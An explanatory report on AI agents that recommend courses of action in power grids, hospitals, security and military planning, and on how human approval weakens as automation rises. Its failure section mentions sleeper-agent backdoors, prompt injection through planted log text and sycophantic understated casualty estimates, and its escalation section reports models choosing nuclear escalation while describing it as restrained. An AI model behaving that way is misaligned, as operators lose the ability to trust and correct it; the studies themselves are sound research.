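# AI Agents That Recommend Courses of Action, and the Limits of Human-in-the-Loop Control

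## What is an agentic decision-support system, and where is one used?

An agentic decision-support system is an AI system that uses data and software tools over several steps to pursue a goal, then recommends actions that a person must approve. Military staffs, hospitals, power-grid control rooms and computer-security teams use such systems, or close relatives of them, in operational settings, meaning live work where time is limited and decisions have physical, medical, financial or security consequences. A person makes the final decision in all of these settings, but whether their approval is an effective check on the software depends largely on how much the software has already determined before anyone looks at the screen.

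In the control room of a national high-voltage grid, an operator might see a forecast that one line will carry more power than it safely can that afternoon. If the line fails, its load will move to neighbouring lines and may overload them, which is one way a large blackout starts. An agentic decision-support system has processed the weather and demand forecasts, run a model of the grid forward hour by hour and tested many switching plans in simulation. It shows the operator three ranked responses. The first is to reconnect the lines at a substation so that the power takes another route. The second, which engineers call redispatch, is to have one power station produce less and another, beyond the bottleneck, produce more. The third is to order a wind farm to cut its output. The system lists the cost and expected line loadings for each. The operator must choose one, alter one or reject all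 three before the afternoon peak.

The software in this scene is an AI agent, a program that receives a goal, works out its own intermediate steps, calls on tools such as a simulator, and uses the results to continue until it has something to offer. Each of the three responses is a course of action, a specific plan with its steps, resources and timing. Together they form the option set, which includes only the courses of action on the screen, not everything the operator could do. An operator in a hurry will rarely think of plans the software discarded early. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military uses, that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

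The operator has final authority if she has both the recognised right and the practical power to accept, change or reject a recommendation. If she has the right to refuse but no time to find a reason for refusing, she lacks the practical power. She is a human in the loop because nothing happens on the grid until she approves. If the software switched the substation by itself while she watched, ready to stop it, she would be a human on the loop.

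She overrides the system when she rejects or alters its recommendation, and defers to it when she adopts its choice in place of her own judgement. Deferral isn't always a mistake, since the system may well be right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Her best defence is probably situation awareness, which is an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

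The scene is invented, but a similar tool is in service in the Netherlands. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a program called GridOptions that proposes ways to relieve overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded operators using it and broke the work into twenty steps. The operator picks a day and a data source, looks at the default strategy for the grid, finds the congested hours and opens a table to see which lines are overloaded and by how much. After that, she adds the tool's alternative strategies to the overview, compares them and inspects the line loadings under the one that looks best. If she doesn't know the substation's layout by heart, she opens a drawing of it to see which switches to move. She also has to carry out the plan herself, because GridOptions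 doesn't move switches.

### Four stages and ten levels

Engineers were classifying such arrangements long before current AI. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another.

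Intensive care can involve all four stages. In acquisition, monitors collect heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, and an alarm alerts a nurse to abnormal ones. In analysis, software combines the readings and estimates that the patient probably has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In action selection, the software proposes an antibiotic, a volume of fluid and a drug to raise the blood pressure, at a stated rate. Finally, an infusion pump delivers the drug and adjusts the flow. A hospital can automate any of these stages without automating the others. For example, a doctor may choose the treatment unaided after a fully automatic diagnosis, or make the diagnosis herself and let software work out the dose.

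The level of automation is how much the machine does within a stage. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Later authors usually reproduce a condensed version with ten steps.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help with the decision | Decides and acts alone |
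| 2 | Shows the full range of alternatives | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Accepts or rejects it, then acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it in time | Can veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
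| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own rules call for it | May never learn of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

An analytic tool is software that detects, measures, predicts or summarises, and leaves the choice of response to the person. It covers the first two stages. The scale concerns decisions and actions, so an analytic tool stays at level 1 however sophisticated its analysis. A system that recommends a response reaches the third stage and falls between levels 2 and 5. Level 5 is the last with a human in the loop. At level 6 the system acts unless the person objects, which puts the person on the loop. From level 7 upwards the person learns of the action only afterwards, if at all, and at the top of the scale the term "on the loop" hardly applies.

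Three programs for grid control rooms show how much the level of automation can vary within one trade. VDE (2026), the German association of electrical engineers, describes GridCompanion, an assistant that the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented in April 2026. It helps control-room staff with their analyses and does not intervene in the grid, which makes it an analytic tool. GridOptions offers a handful of strategies and leaves the switching to people, so it belongs at level 2 or 3. A design in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) reaches level 5. The assistant produces recommendations in under three seconds, the operator confirms the best candidate, and the software continues from the new state of the grid. Its developers started with an agent trained for fully autonomous control and added the operator's confirmation, without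 which the design would be near the top of the scale.

The levels are a rough guide. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken them more seriously than he expected, and critics object that a single line from manual to automatic cannot represent a design in which both the machine and the person do more. Whole products are also hard to place because they tend to span several stages. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of military decision support, defines a decision-support system by six functions: taking in data, generating insights for individual users, letting users build their own displays, automating steps that follow a decision, sharing a common body of knowledge, and connecting directly to existing systems. These functions range from the first stage to the fourth, so it makes more sense to ask what each one does than to classify the whole product.

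Authors also disagree on where analysis ends. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) include generating recommendations in the work of an "analytic tool" because they consider the human operator's judgement still active and visible at that point. The four-stage model puts the boundary earlier, between interpreting a situation and selecting a response. The earlier boundary is more useful because people appear to cope worse with automation failures once the automation has begun selecting actions for them.

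### Where such systems are in use

Power grids have some of the clearest examples. The software recommends remedies for congestion and the operator decides, and a few tools are past the trial stage. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that software for choosing switching plans was partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, though it still considers the technology immature. One tool, GridOptions, had eight users in 2025, all senior operators. Their answers on trust gave a moderate score of 69 out of 100, and the three who also completed a usability questionnaire rated the tool very easy to use. Viebahn and colleagues did not test what happens when the tool offers a poor solution. Koster (2025) observed the same control room and, in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, describes one-way communication in which the tool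 gives context and recommendations but the operator cannot reply.

Much of the European research is done within AI4REALNET, a project with European Union and Swiss funding that develops AI assistants for electricity, railways and air traffic. Its official summary, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world Network operation*, covers the work up to September 2025 and describes recommendations for operators in all three sectors, tested on simulated networks. An open-source successor for electricity grids will suggest ways to reroute power or redispatch power stations, and will estimate its own uncertainty. The successor's project page, LF Energy's *AINETUS*, lists it at the "sandbox" stage, the first stage for a new project.

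In air traffic control, human operators, from flight planners to the controllers who direct aircraft, bear ultimate responsibility for safety, as Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. They explain that automated advice is appealing because the number of flights an airspace can take is limited mainly by how much traffic its controllers can monitor. Some of the proposed tools balance flights and controllers' workloads up to seven days ahead, which leaves people ample time to review a recommendation. One AI4REALNET tool, now being tested in simulated airspace, suggests how to redraw the boundaries between controllers' sectors while a person guides the search.

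Hospitals have routinely used clinical decision support for years, mostly for narrow tasks. Prescribing software, for example, proposes a dose, warns that two drugs interact or suggests a standard set of orders for a suspected infection, and a doctor or pharmacist accepts or dismisses the advice. Agents that read a patient's whole record and propose a treatment plan have been used in actual patient care for a much shorter time.

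Computer-security teams use software that groups alerts into an incident and suggests a response for an analyst to approve, such as cutting an infected laptop off from the network, suspending a user's account or blocking an address. These products are commercially available and used daily, and many let the customer choose which responses need approval. A company can require an analyst to approve the suspension of an executive's account (in the loop) but let the software quarantine an email attachment on its own while an analyst supervises and can step in (on the loop).

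Military use has grown fastest. The Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports, troop positions and supply data in one map-based display. Much of this is analysis, but the platform also recommends courses of action. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out a given strike. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one and orders the strike from the same screen. The trade publication DefenseScoop (2026) reports that users can also generate and compare different courses of action in the system where they draw up the plan. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026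 that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recount that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with Maven in August 2020, without much success, but had made it central to its targeting by 2022. The corps then needed about 20 people for work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Officials and analysts often repeat this comparison, though it is between a peacetime exercise and a war. Maven's growth since then is easier to verify. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. By early 2026, every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as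 transport) had licences. heise online's *Palantir* reports that NATO has had its own version since 2025.

On October 1, 2026, the Marine Corps gave all its commands, including the reserves, access to the Maven Smart System. Before then, only certain units could use it, and only over a single secret network (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Palantir's contract has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

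Not all of Maven's hundred thousand users are choosing among ranked strikes. Marines, for instance, now file routine situation reports through a Maven application, which involves no recommendation. It is also unclear how much of the platform is agentic. Defense One (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Maven has used, does not itself recommend targets and mainly helps coordinate the other modules. CSIS cites a former technology chief of the programme who said that language models can help analysts develop possible courses of action, and describes a Palantir demonstration in which an agent took in drone detections and recommended next steps. The two accounts are compatible, since picking a target and planning a response are different tasks. Public descriptions suggest that at least the ranked list of weapons comes from an older kind of algorithm.

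## How does the system produce and rank its options?

Someone states a goal, and software then gathers data, drafts candidate plans, tests and scores them, and sorts them into a ranked list. The steps are much the same for an air strike as for an overloaded power line. Errors can enter at any step, but the person who approves the result may see only the final list.

### From a goal to tested plans

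COA-GPT, an experimental planning assistant for army commanders, is a good system to follow step by step because its developers published the prompts. It uses GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that is now several generations old (Goecks and Waytowich, *COA-GPT*, 2024). Newer planning systems use better models and undergo tougher tests, but they go through similar steps.

The user starts by stating a goal and its constraints. In COA-GPT's test mission, the goal was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize a position in the far corner of the map. Standing instructions required the model to give every friendly unit one command from a short list and barred it from giving orders to enemy units. The prompt also contained excerpts from army doctrine on ways to attack and defend, so the researchers didn't have to retrain the model.

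The next step is data fusion, which combines information from different sources into one picture. This was easy in COA-GPT's test because the model received a written description of the river and its four bridges, and a list of every unit on both sides with its type and exact position. In a real war, nobody has such a complete list of enemy units. In a hypothetical case that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, the software has to identify a target by combining intercepted conversations, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by people nearby. Grid software similarly has to combine meter readings, weather forecasts and maintenance schedules, some of which may be hours older than others.

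Candidate plans can come from an optimiser or from a language model. An optimiser, or search algorithm, works on a problem that someone has expressed in numbers. For example, thirty switches with two positions each have more than a billion possible settings, too many to simulate one by one, so the software starts from promising settings, changes a few switches at a time and keeps whatever improves the result. A language model drafts a plan in words or code, based on its training and the prompt. It can work from a goal in plain English, but the method doesn't guarantee that the plan is physically possible. Some developers therefore build limits into the planning process. *IFPV* (2026), a framework for military planning, has language models write plans within a structured workflow that accounts for space, resources and coordination between units.

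COA-GPT returned each plan as a name, a short strategy and a command for every unit. In the strategy, the model had to explain why the plan was feasible, suited to the mission, worth the sacrifices it would require and clearly different from the others. Because the model wrote these justifications itself, they were not evidence that the plan would work.

Testing is supposed to catch plans that won't work. The simplest tests are rules that reject, for example, a flight that needs more fuel than the aircraft carries or a drug the patient is allergic to. Simulation is more demanding because it runs the plan forward and records what happens. Goecks and Waytowich ran their simulations in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with the game's siege tanks standing in for Abrams tanks. The enemy followed a script in which ground units went to fixed positions at the river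 crossings and fired at anything in range, while aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

A plan that beats a scripted enemy may fail against one that adapts. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra and Kanhai, 2026) measured the difference in 50 synthetic scenarios. The friendly side's win rate fell from 92% to 82% when the opponent could draw eight possible responses and play the best. A more elaborate planner, in which five agents proposed plans and revised them after criticism, also won 82% of the time. The benchmark is small and its developers call the evidence preliminary, but a drop of ten percentage points is large. IFPV also tests plans against a simulated adversary instead of a fixed set of rules.

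In some newer simulations, a language model plays the opponent and also judges the outcome. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, objects that the model's language then determines both what each side attempts and what happens as a result. A plan could be judged successful because it reads well. Matlin argues that these simulations should not inform real planning without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can inspect.

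COA-GPT ran its simulations only after the commander had approved the final plan, so the results came too late to help with the choice.

### How scores become a ranking

Once the tests have produced numbers, the software needs a way to put the options in order. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard method is expected utility. For an option *a* with several possible outcomes *s*:

EU(a) = Σ p(s | a) × u(s)

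Here p(s | a) is the probability of outcome *s* if the operator chooses *a*, and u(s) is a score for how good that outcome would be. The formula multiplies the two for each outcome and adds up the results. Suppose a switching plan has a 90% chance of relieving an overloaded line, worth 100 points, and a 10% chance of achieving nothing, worth 0. Its expected utility is 90. Redispatch is certain to work but costs more, so its expected utility is 85, and the system ranks the switching plan first. If a new weather forecast lowers the switching plan's chance of success to 80%, its expected utility drops to 80 and the system ranks redispatch first.

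Often the difficulty is that several aims compete. Designers then tend to use a weighted sum:

V(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + … + wₙxₙ(a)

Each *x* is the option's score on one aim, and each *w* is that aim's weight in the total. The weights add up to 1.

In the earlier example of an overloaded line, the software might score three hypothetical plans from 0 to 1 on safety and on continuity of supply. Plan A shuts down a large factory for the afternoon. This leaves a wide margin on the line but interrupts the factory's supply, so A scores 0.9 on safety and 0.4 on continuity. Plan B shifts generation between power stations (redispatch). Everyone keeps their electricity, but the line stays close to its limit, so B scores 0.6 on safety and 0.8 on continuity. Plan C does the same with a slower power station and scores 0.5 and 0.7.

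C is worse than B on both aims. In the language of decision theory, B dominates C, and the software can drop C whatever the weights are. A and B are harder to separate because each is better at something. If safety has weight *w*, continuity has weight 1 − *w*, and the totals are:

A: 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w

B: 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.2w

The two are equal when 0.7w = 0.4, which makes *w* about 0.57. Below that B comes first, and above it A does.

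| Weight on safety | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.54 | A |

Whether the right weight is 0.5 or 0.6 depends on how much interruption a society should accept for a given gain in safety. That is a value judgement, which no measurement of the grid can settle. Someone made it when they configured the software, perhaps years earlier, and the operator who sees "1. Plan A, 2. Plan B" may never learn what it was.

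A small scoring error could also change the ranking. At a weight of 0.6, A leads by only 0.02, so if the software has overestimated A's safety score by 0.05, B should be first.

A weighted sum can also rule out a good compromise. Suppose a fourth plan, D, scores 0.7 on safety and 0.6 on continuity. Neither A nor B dominates it, since it is safer than B and interrupts supply less than A. But its total is 0.6 + 0.1w, which is below the better of A and B at every weight. An operator who sees only the top plan will never see D, even if she would have preferred it. Dropping dominated options is also risky, because C is worse only on the two aims that someone chose to score, and it might be much easier to reverse.

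COA-GPT's test used weights of this kind. A plan gained 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and for each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and for each retreat over a bridge. Few commanders would accept this scoring without argument, because trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit leaves the score unchanged and a scout counts as much as a tank.

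Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. With text input alone and no human feedback, COA-GPT scored higher on average than the earlier AI methods. Two rounds of feedback raised its scores further, and the best version scored within 3.4% of a human expert. The feedback was the same each time and included substantial tactical guidance, such as sending two groups against the enemy artillery, so the people who wrote it deserve some of the credit. COA-GPT's plans also lost more friendly units than those of the other methods. Its developers suggest that this may be because each unit kept its initial command for the whole battle, while the expert could direct units with a mouse and keyboard throughout.

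After ranking the options, the system has to explain its choice and be ready to redo the list. The explanation can report the scores and weights behind the ranking. It can also be a rationale written by a language model, which may be persuasive without describing how the software arrived at the order. Speed helps most when the list has to be redone. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' hypothetical case, an analyst has a set of strike options when she learns that the target is about to move. She asks for new options that use only aircraft already in the area. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, so the system also updates its estimate of civilian harm. The officers must then weigh the greater harm against the chance that the target escapes.

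### The US Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has compared planning software with military staff in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, dealt with the narrow decision of which aircraft and weapon to use against an identified target. According to Henley's official Air Force account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, seven teams of developers, six from companies and one from the Air Force, had two weeks to watch crews work without AI and build tools to help them. The final demonstrations compared crews using the tools with crews working without them.

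The tools produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while staff using traditional methods produced three in about 16 minutes. Major General Robert Claude, who gave reporters these figures, added that some of the tools' plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle, which take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He blamed the two-week schedule for the errors, because it left too little time to build in checks.

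Henley says the software's accuracy is "on par with human performance". That doesn't contradict the general, since people make unworkable plans too. The Air Force estimated that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. According to the same account, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. No commander will read 300 plans, so the ranking largely determines which ones anybody considers.

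DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with a broader set of problems and participants from the US, Canada and Britain. Participants had to plan airstrikes, reroute aircraft whose home base was damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People took about 19 minutes, while the software could produce a plan in under a minute.

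The result is impressive, but the comparison favoured the software in several ways. Most of the participants knew little beyond Air Force operations in the air, and they had one hour for problems the organisers had chosen to take them out of their comfort zone. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand. People under pressure forgot or misremembered parts of them, but the makers of the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports these caveats, most of which came from the colonel in charge.

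The 97% is for the best tool, while the 48% is for the staff as a group, so a fairer test would compare the best of each or the average of each. The organisers observed no hallucinations, in which a language model confidently makes things up. But they had to add weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it, and weather had caused a tool to make mistakes in DASH-2. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

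The experiments show that software can draft tactical plans much faster than people can, and that the plans can be good when the data is well prepared. A lieutenant who took part in DASH-3 called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. It is less clear how well the tools would work with the messy, classified and partly wrong data of a real operation.

Later experiments have linked more of the steps. One in May 2026 combined tools that identify targets, match weapons to them and generate courses of action. A captain who took part said his team could now do five or six tasks an hour instead of one, according to the Taiwanese news report *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (商傳媒, 2026). *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying in July that it was still analysing the data but that decisions appeared to be much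 faster. Another two-week event that month put a member of the Space Force in charge of a mixed crew to find out whether people face the same planning problems in space as in the air. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the organisers think they do.

### How recommendations go wrong

The infrared weapon under a cloudy sky is a case of missing information, and outdated information can cause similar errors. In the expected-utility example, software that still had the morning's forecast would keep recommending the switching plan after redispatch had become the better choice. A treatment plan based on last night's blood test can be wrong for the same reason. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so nothing in the ranking would alert the user.

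Sometimes the best response isn't among the candidates. COA-GPT's instructions listed two commands, one to move to a place while attacking anything on the way and one to attack a particular enemy unit, so every plan it could write involved attacking. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in their multiple-choice test of language models. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models picked it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. Those 14 arms-control answers all proposed conditional cooperation, whereas the original options were only cooperation or refusal.

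A system can also pursue the wrong objective, usually because the right one is hard to measure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of targeting software that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easier to confirm. People made much the same mistake long before AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), which uses COA-GPT as a case study, compares planning by numbers with the "body count" in Vietnam, where the Pentagon measured progress by enemy dead. Careers came to depend on the count, and units inflated it to please their superiors. In a later survey, only 2% of American commanders thought it was a good measure of success.

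Gallitelli also argues that morale, surprise and an enemy's determination cannot be measured at all, so no refinement of the score will capture them. This is a fair objection to treating a score as a forecast of victory. It is a weaker objection to using a score to compare two routes to the same bridge, because morale and surprise may be much the same on both.

An adversary can manipulate the data the system uses. False sensor signals during an operation can make it misidentify a target. Corrupted training data can teach a model errors that are hard to detect later. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but act against their operators when a particular trigger appears. Civilian systems face similar attacks. For instance, if a language model reads a company's security logs, an intruder can plant text in the logs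 that the model may treat as instructions.

Language models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A planning system might report too low an estimate of civilian casualties because an accurate one would hinder the mission. Systems that revise plans in conversation are probably the most prone to this, since a commander who keeps pushing for a bolder plan can usually get one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced models, and consider it plausible that they would also affect military decision support. It is much harder to know how often they occur in systems now in service.

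### Escalation in simulated crises

Escalatory advice has attracted the most research. A plan can be tactically sound and still provoke a response that leaves everyone worse off, and a score that counts only the immediate battle will miss that harm. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider and colleagues, 2024) put five language models of the time in charge of simulated nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

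Later models were no less likely to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three of them played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
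|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes all-out wars that the models did not choose. Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more violent one to represent accidents, and these replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

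Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender, so a lack of such options can't explain these results. No model chose a concession in any game. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

Deadlines seem to make escalation more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from the scenario's. But *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in a more abstract setting, where 65% of standard games ended in conflict, compared with all of the games that had a fixed end. Game theory predicts this because the last round has no future cooperation to protect, so each player expects betrayal, and the same reasoning then applies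 to the round before. Conflict fell to 42.5% of games when the players could communicate.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and let the AI players set their own goals. The players defused the crisis, and did so again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave that side an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the game's objective matters more than the model's disposition. They don't claim to have settled the question, because they ran each version only a few times and their players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. If they are right, the risk enters at the first step of the chain, when a user states the goal.

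In all these studies, models act as leaders. Jensen and colleagues' work is closer to decision support because it asks a model to recommend a course of action to a named state. Scale AI announced it on December 3, 2026, as joint work with CSIS (*Introducing NDM Bench*, 2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by varying the state and the wording. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

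In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended actual use less than 2% of the time. These rates are far below those in Payne's games, though the two aren't directly comparable because a crisis can't build up over many turns in a single question. The average rate was 31% when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate for three of the eight models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

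The inconsistency of this advice may be more worrying for anyone who has to rely on it. The models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this for 42% of prompts. A commander who asks once sees only one answer and cannot tell that another run could have produced a different one. A consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

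Jensen and colleagues didn't compare the models' answers with human ones, so they can't show that the models are more aggressive than officials would be. They cite an earlier wargame of a US–China crisis in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. The students weren't generals, and their choices weren't necessarily right, but the models' agreement with them at the start of a crisis was a poor guide to what the models would choose later.

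Every model's chosen actions were more severe in the second round than in the first, and the students also escalated, though moderately. But the models' explanations were mostly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk. Payne found a starker mismatch in GPT-5.2's description of its expanded nuclear campaign as "strictly limited to military targets". An officer who read only the rationale could easily mistake the plan for a cautious one.

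## What changes when a system recommends an action instead of analysing a situation?

People usually perform better with a recommendation than with analysis alone when the software is right, and worse when it is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from small laboratory experiments, and a study of professional nuclear crews contradicts part of it. Software that recommends an action also determines which options and aims count before the person starts to choose, an effect that is harder to measure.

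### The same output as a flag or as an instruction

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues changed only how an AI system presented its output. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental-health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

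The researchers deliberately trained a language model to suggest calling the police more often if the man was African-American or Muslim. One group saw its output as a recommendation to call the police. Another saw a flag for risk of violence in the same cases, so both groups received essentially the same information.

Clinicians followed the biased recommendations but not the biased flags. When the model recommended calling the police, their odds of doing so (the chance that they would, divided by the chance that they wouldn't) were 2.82 times as high. With a flag, the ratio was 0.87, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Clinicians without AI advice treated the groups of men alike. Among clinicians given biased recommendations, the odds of calling the police were about one and a half times as high for African-American men as for white men, and the gap for Muslim men was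 similar, but neither gap appeared with flags.

Flags also reduce the influence of good advice. With an unbiased model, a recommendation multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. The experiment was an online questionnaire with two possible answers, which is very different from working in a control room.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested a similar difference in a flight simulator. Their 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's icing state, and nine had a command display, which told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a display of the aircraft's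 state may be the safer choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Rovira and colleagues (2007) found much the same in a simulated command-and-control task, in which 18 participants matched weapons to targets. Reliable automation helped them decide faster. When the aid was right most of the time, its occasional mistakes reduced accuracy more if it recommended decisions than if it only organised information. When the aid was less reliable, both kinds of support reduced accuracy. The finding about the more reliable aid is awkward for buyers, who naturally prefer a system that is usually right.

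### Pooling the experiments

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over a later stage of the work or did more within a stage. They hypothesised that more automation helps in normal operation but makes a failure worse. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

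The experiments measured too many different things to average directly, so the researchers used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by performance, then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

A pair of conditions agrees if the more automated one also did better. Tau is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it ranges from −1, if every pair disagrees, to 1, if every pair agrees. Four conditions make six pairs, so if five agree and one disagrees, tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.51 means that about three pairs in four agree.

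| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Rose with automation | No clear link | Fell with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The benefit in normal operation is fairly consistent, but the drawbacks are less so, and the result for situation awareness only just reached statistical significance. Tau measures how regularly performance rose or fell but not by how much, so a half-second delay and a crash could each count as one lower rank.

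Onnasch and colleagues then looked separately at six experiments that compared support for analysis with support for choosing an action. In these experiments, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. They suggest that choosing the action themselves helps people maintain the situation awareness they need to take over.

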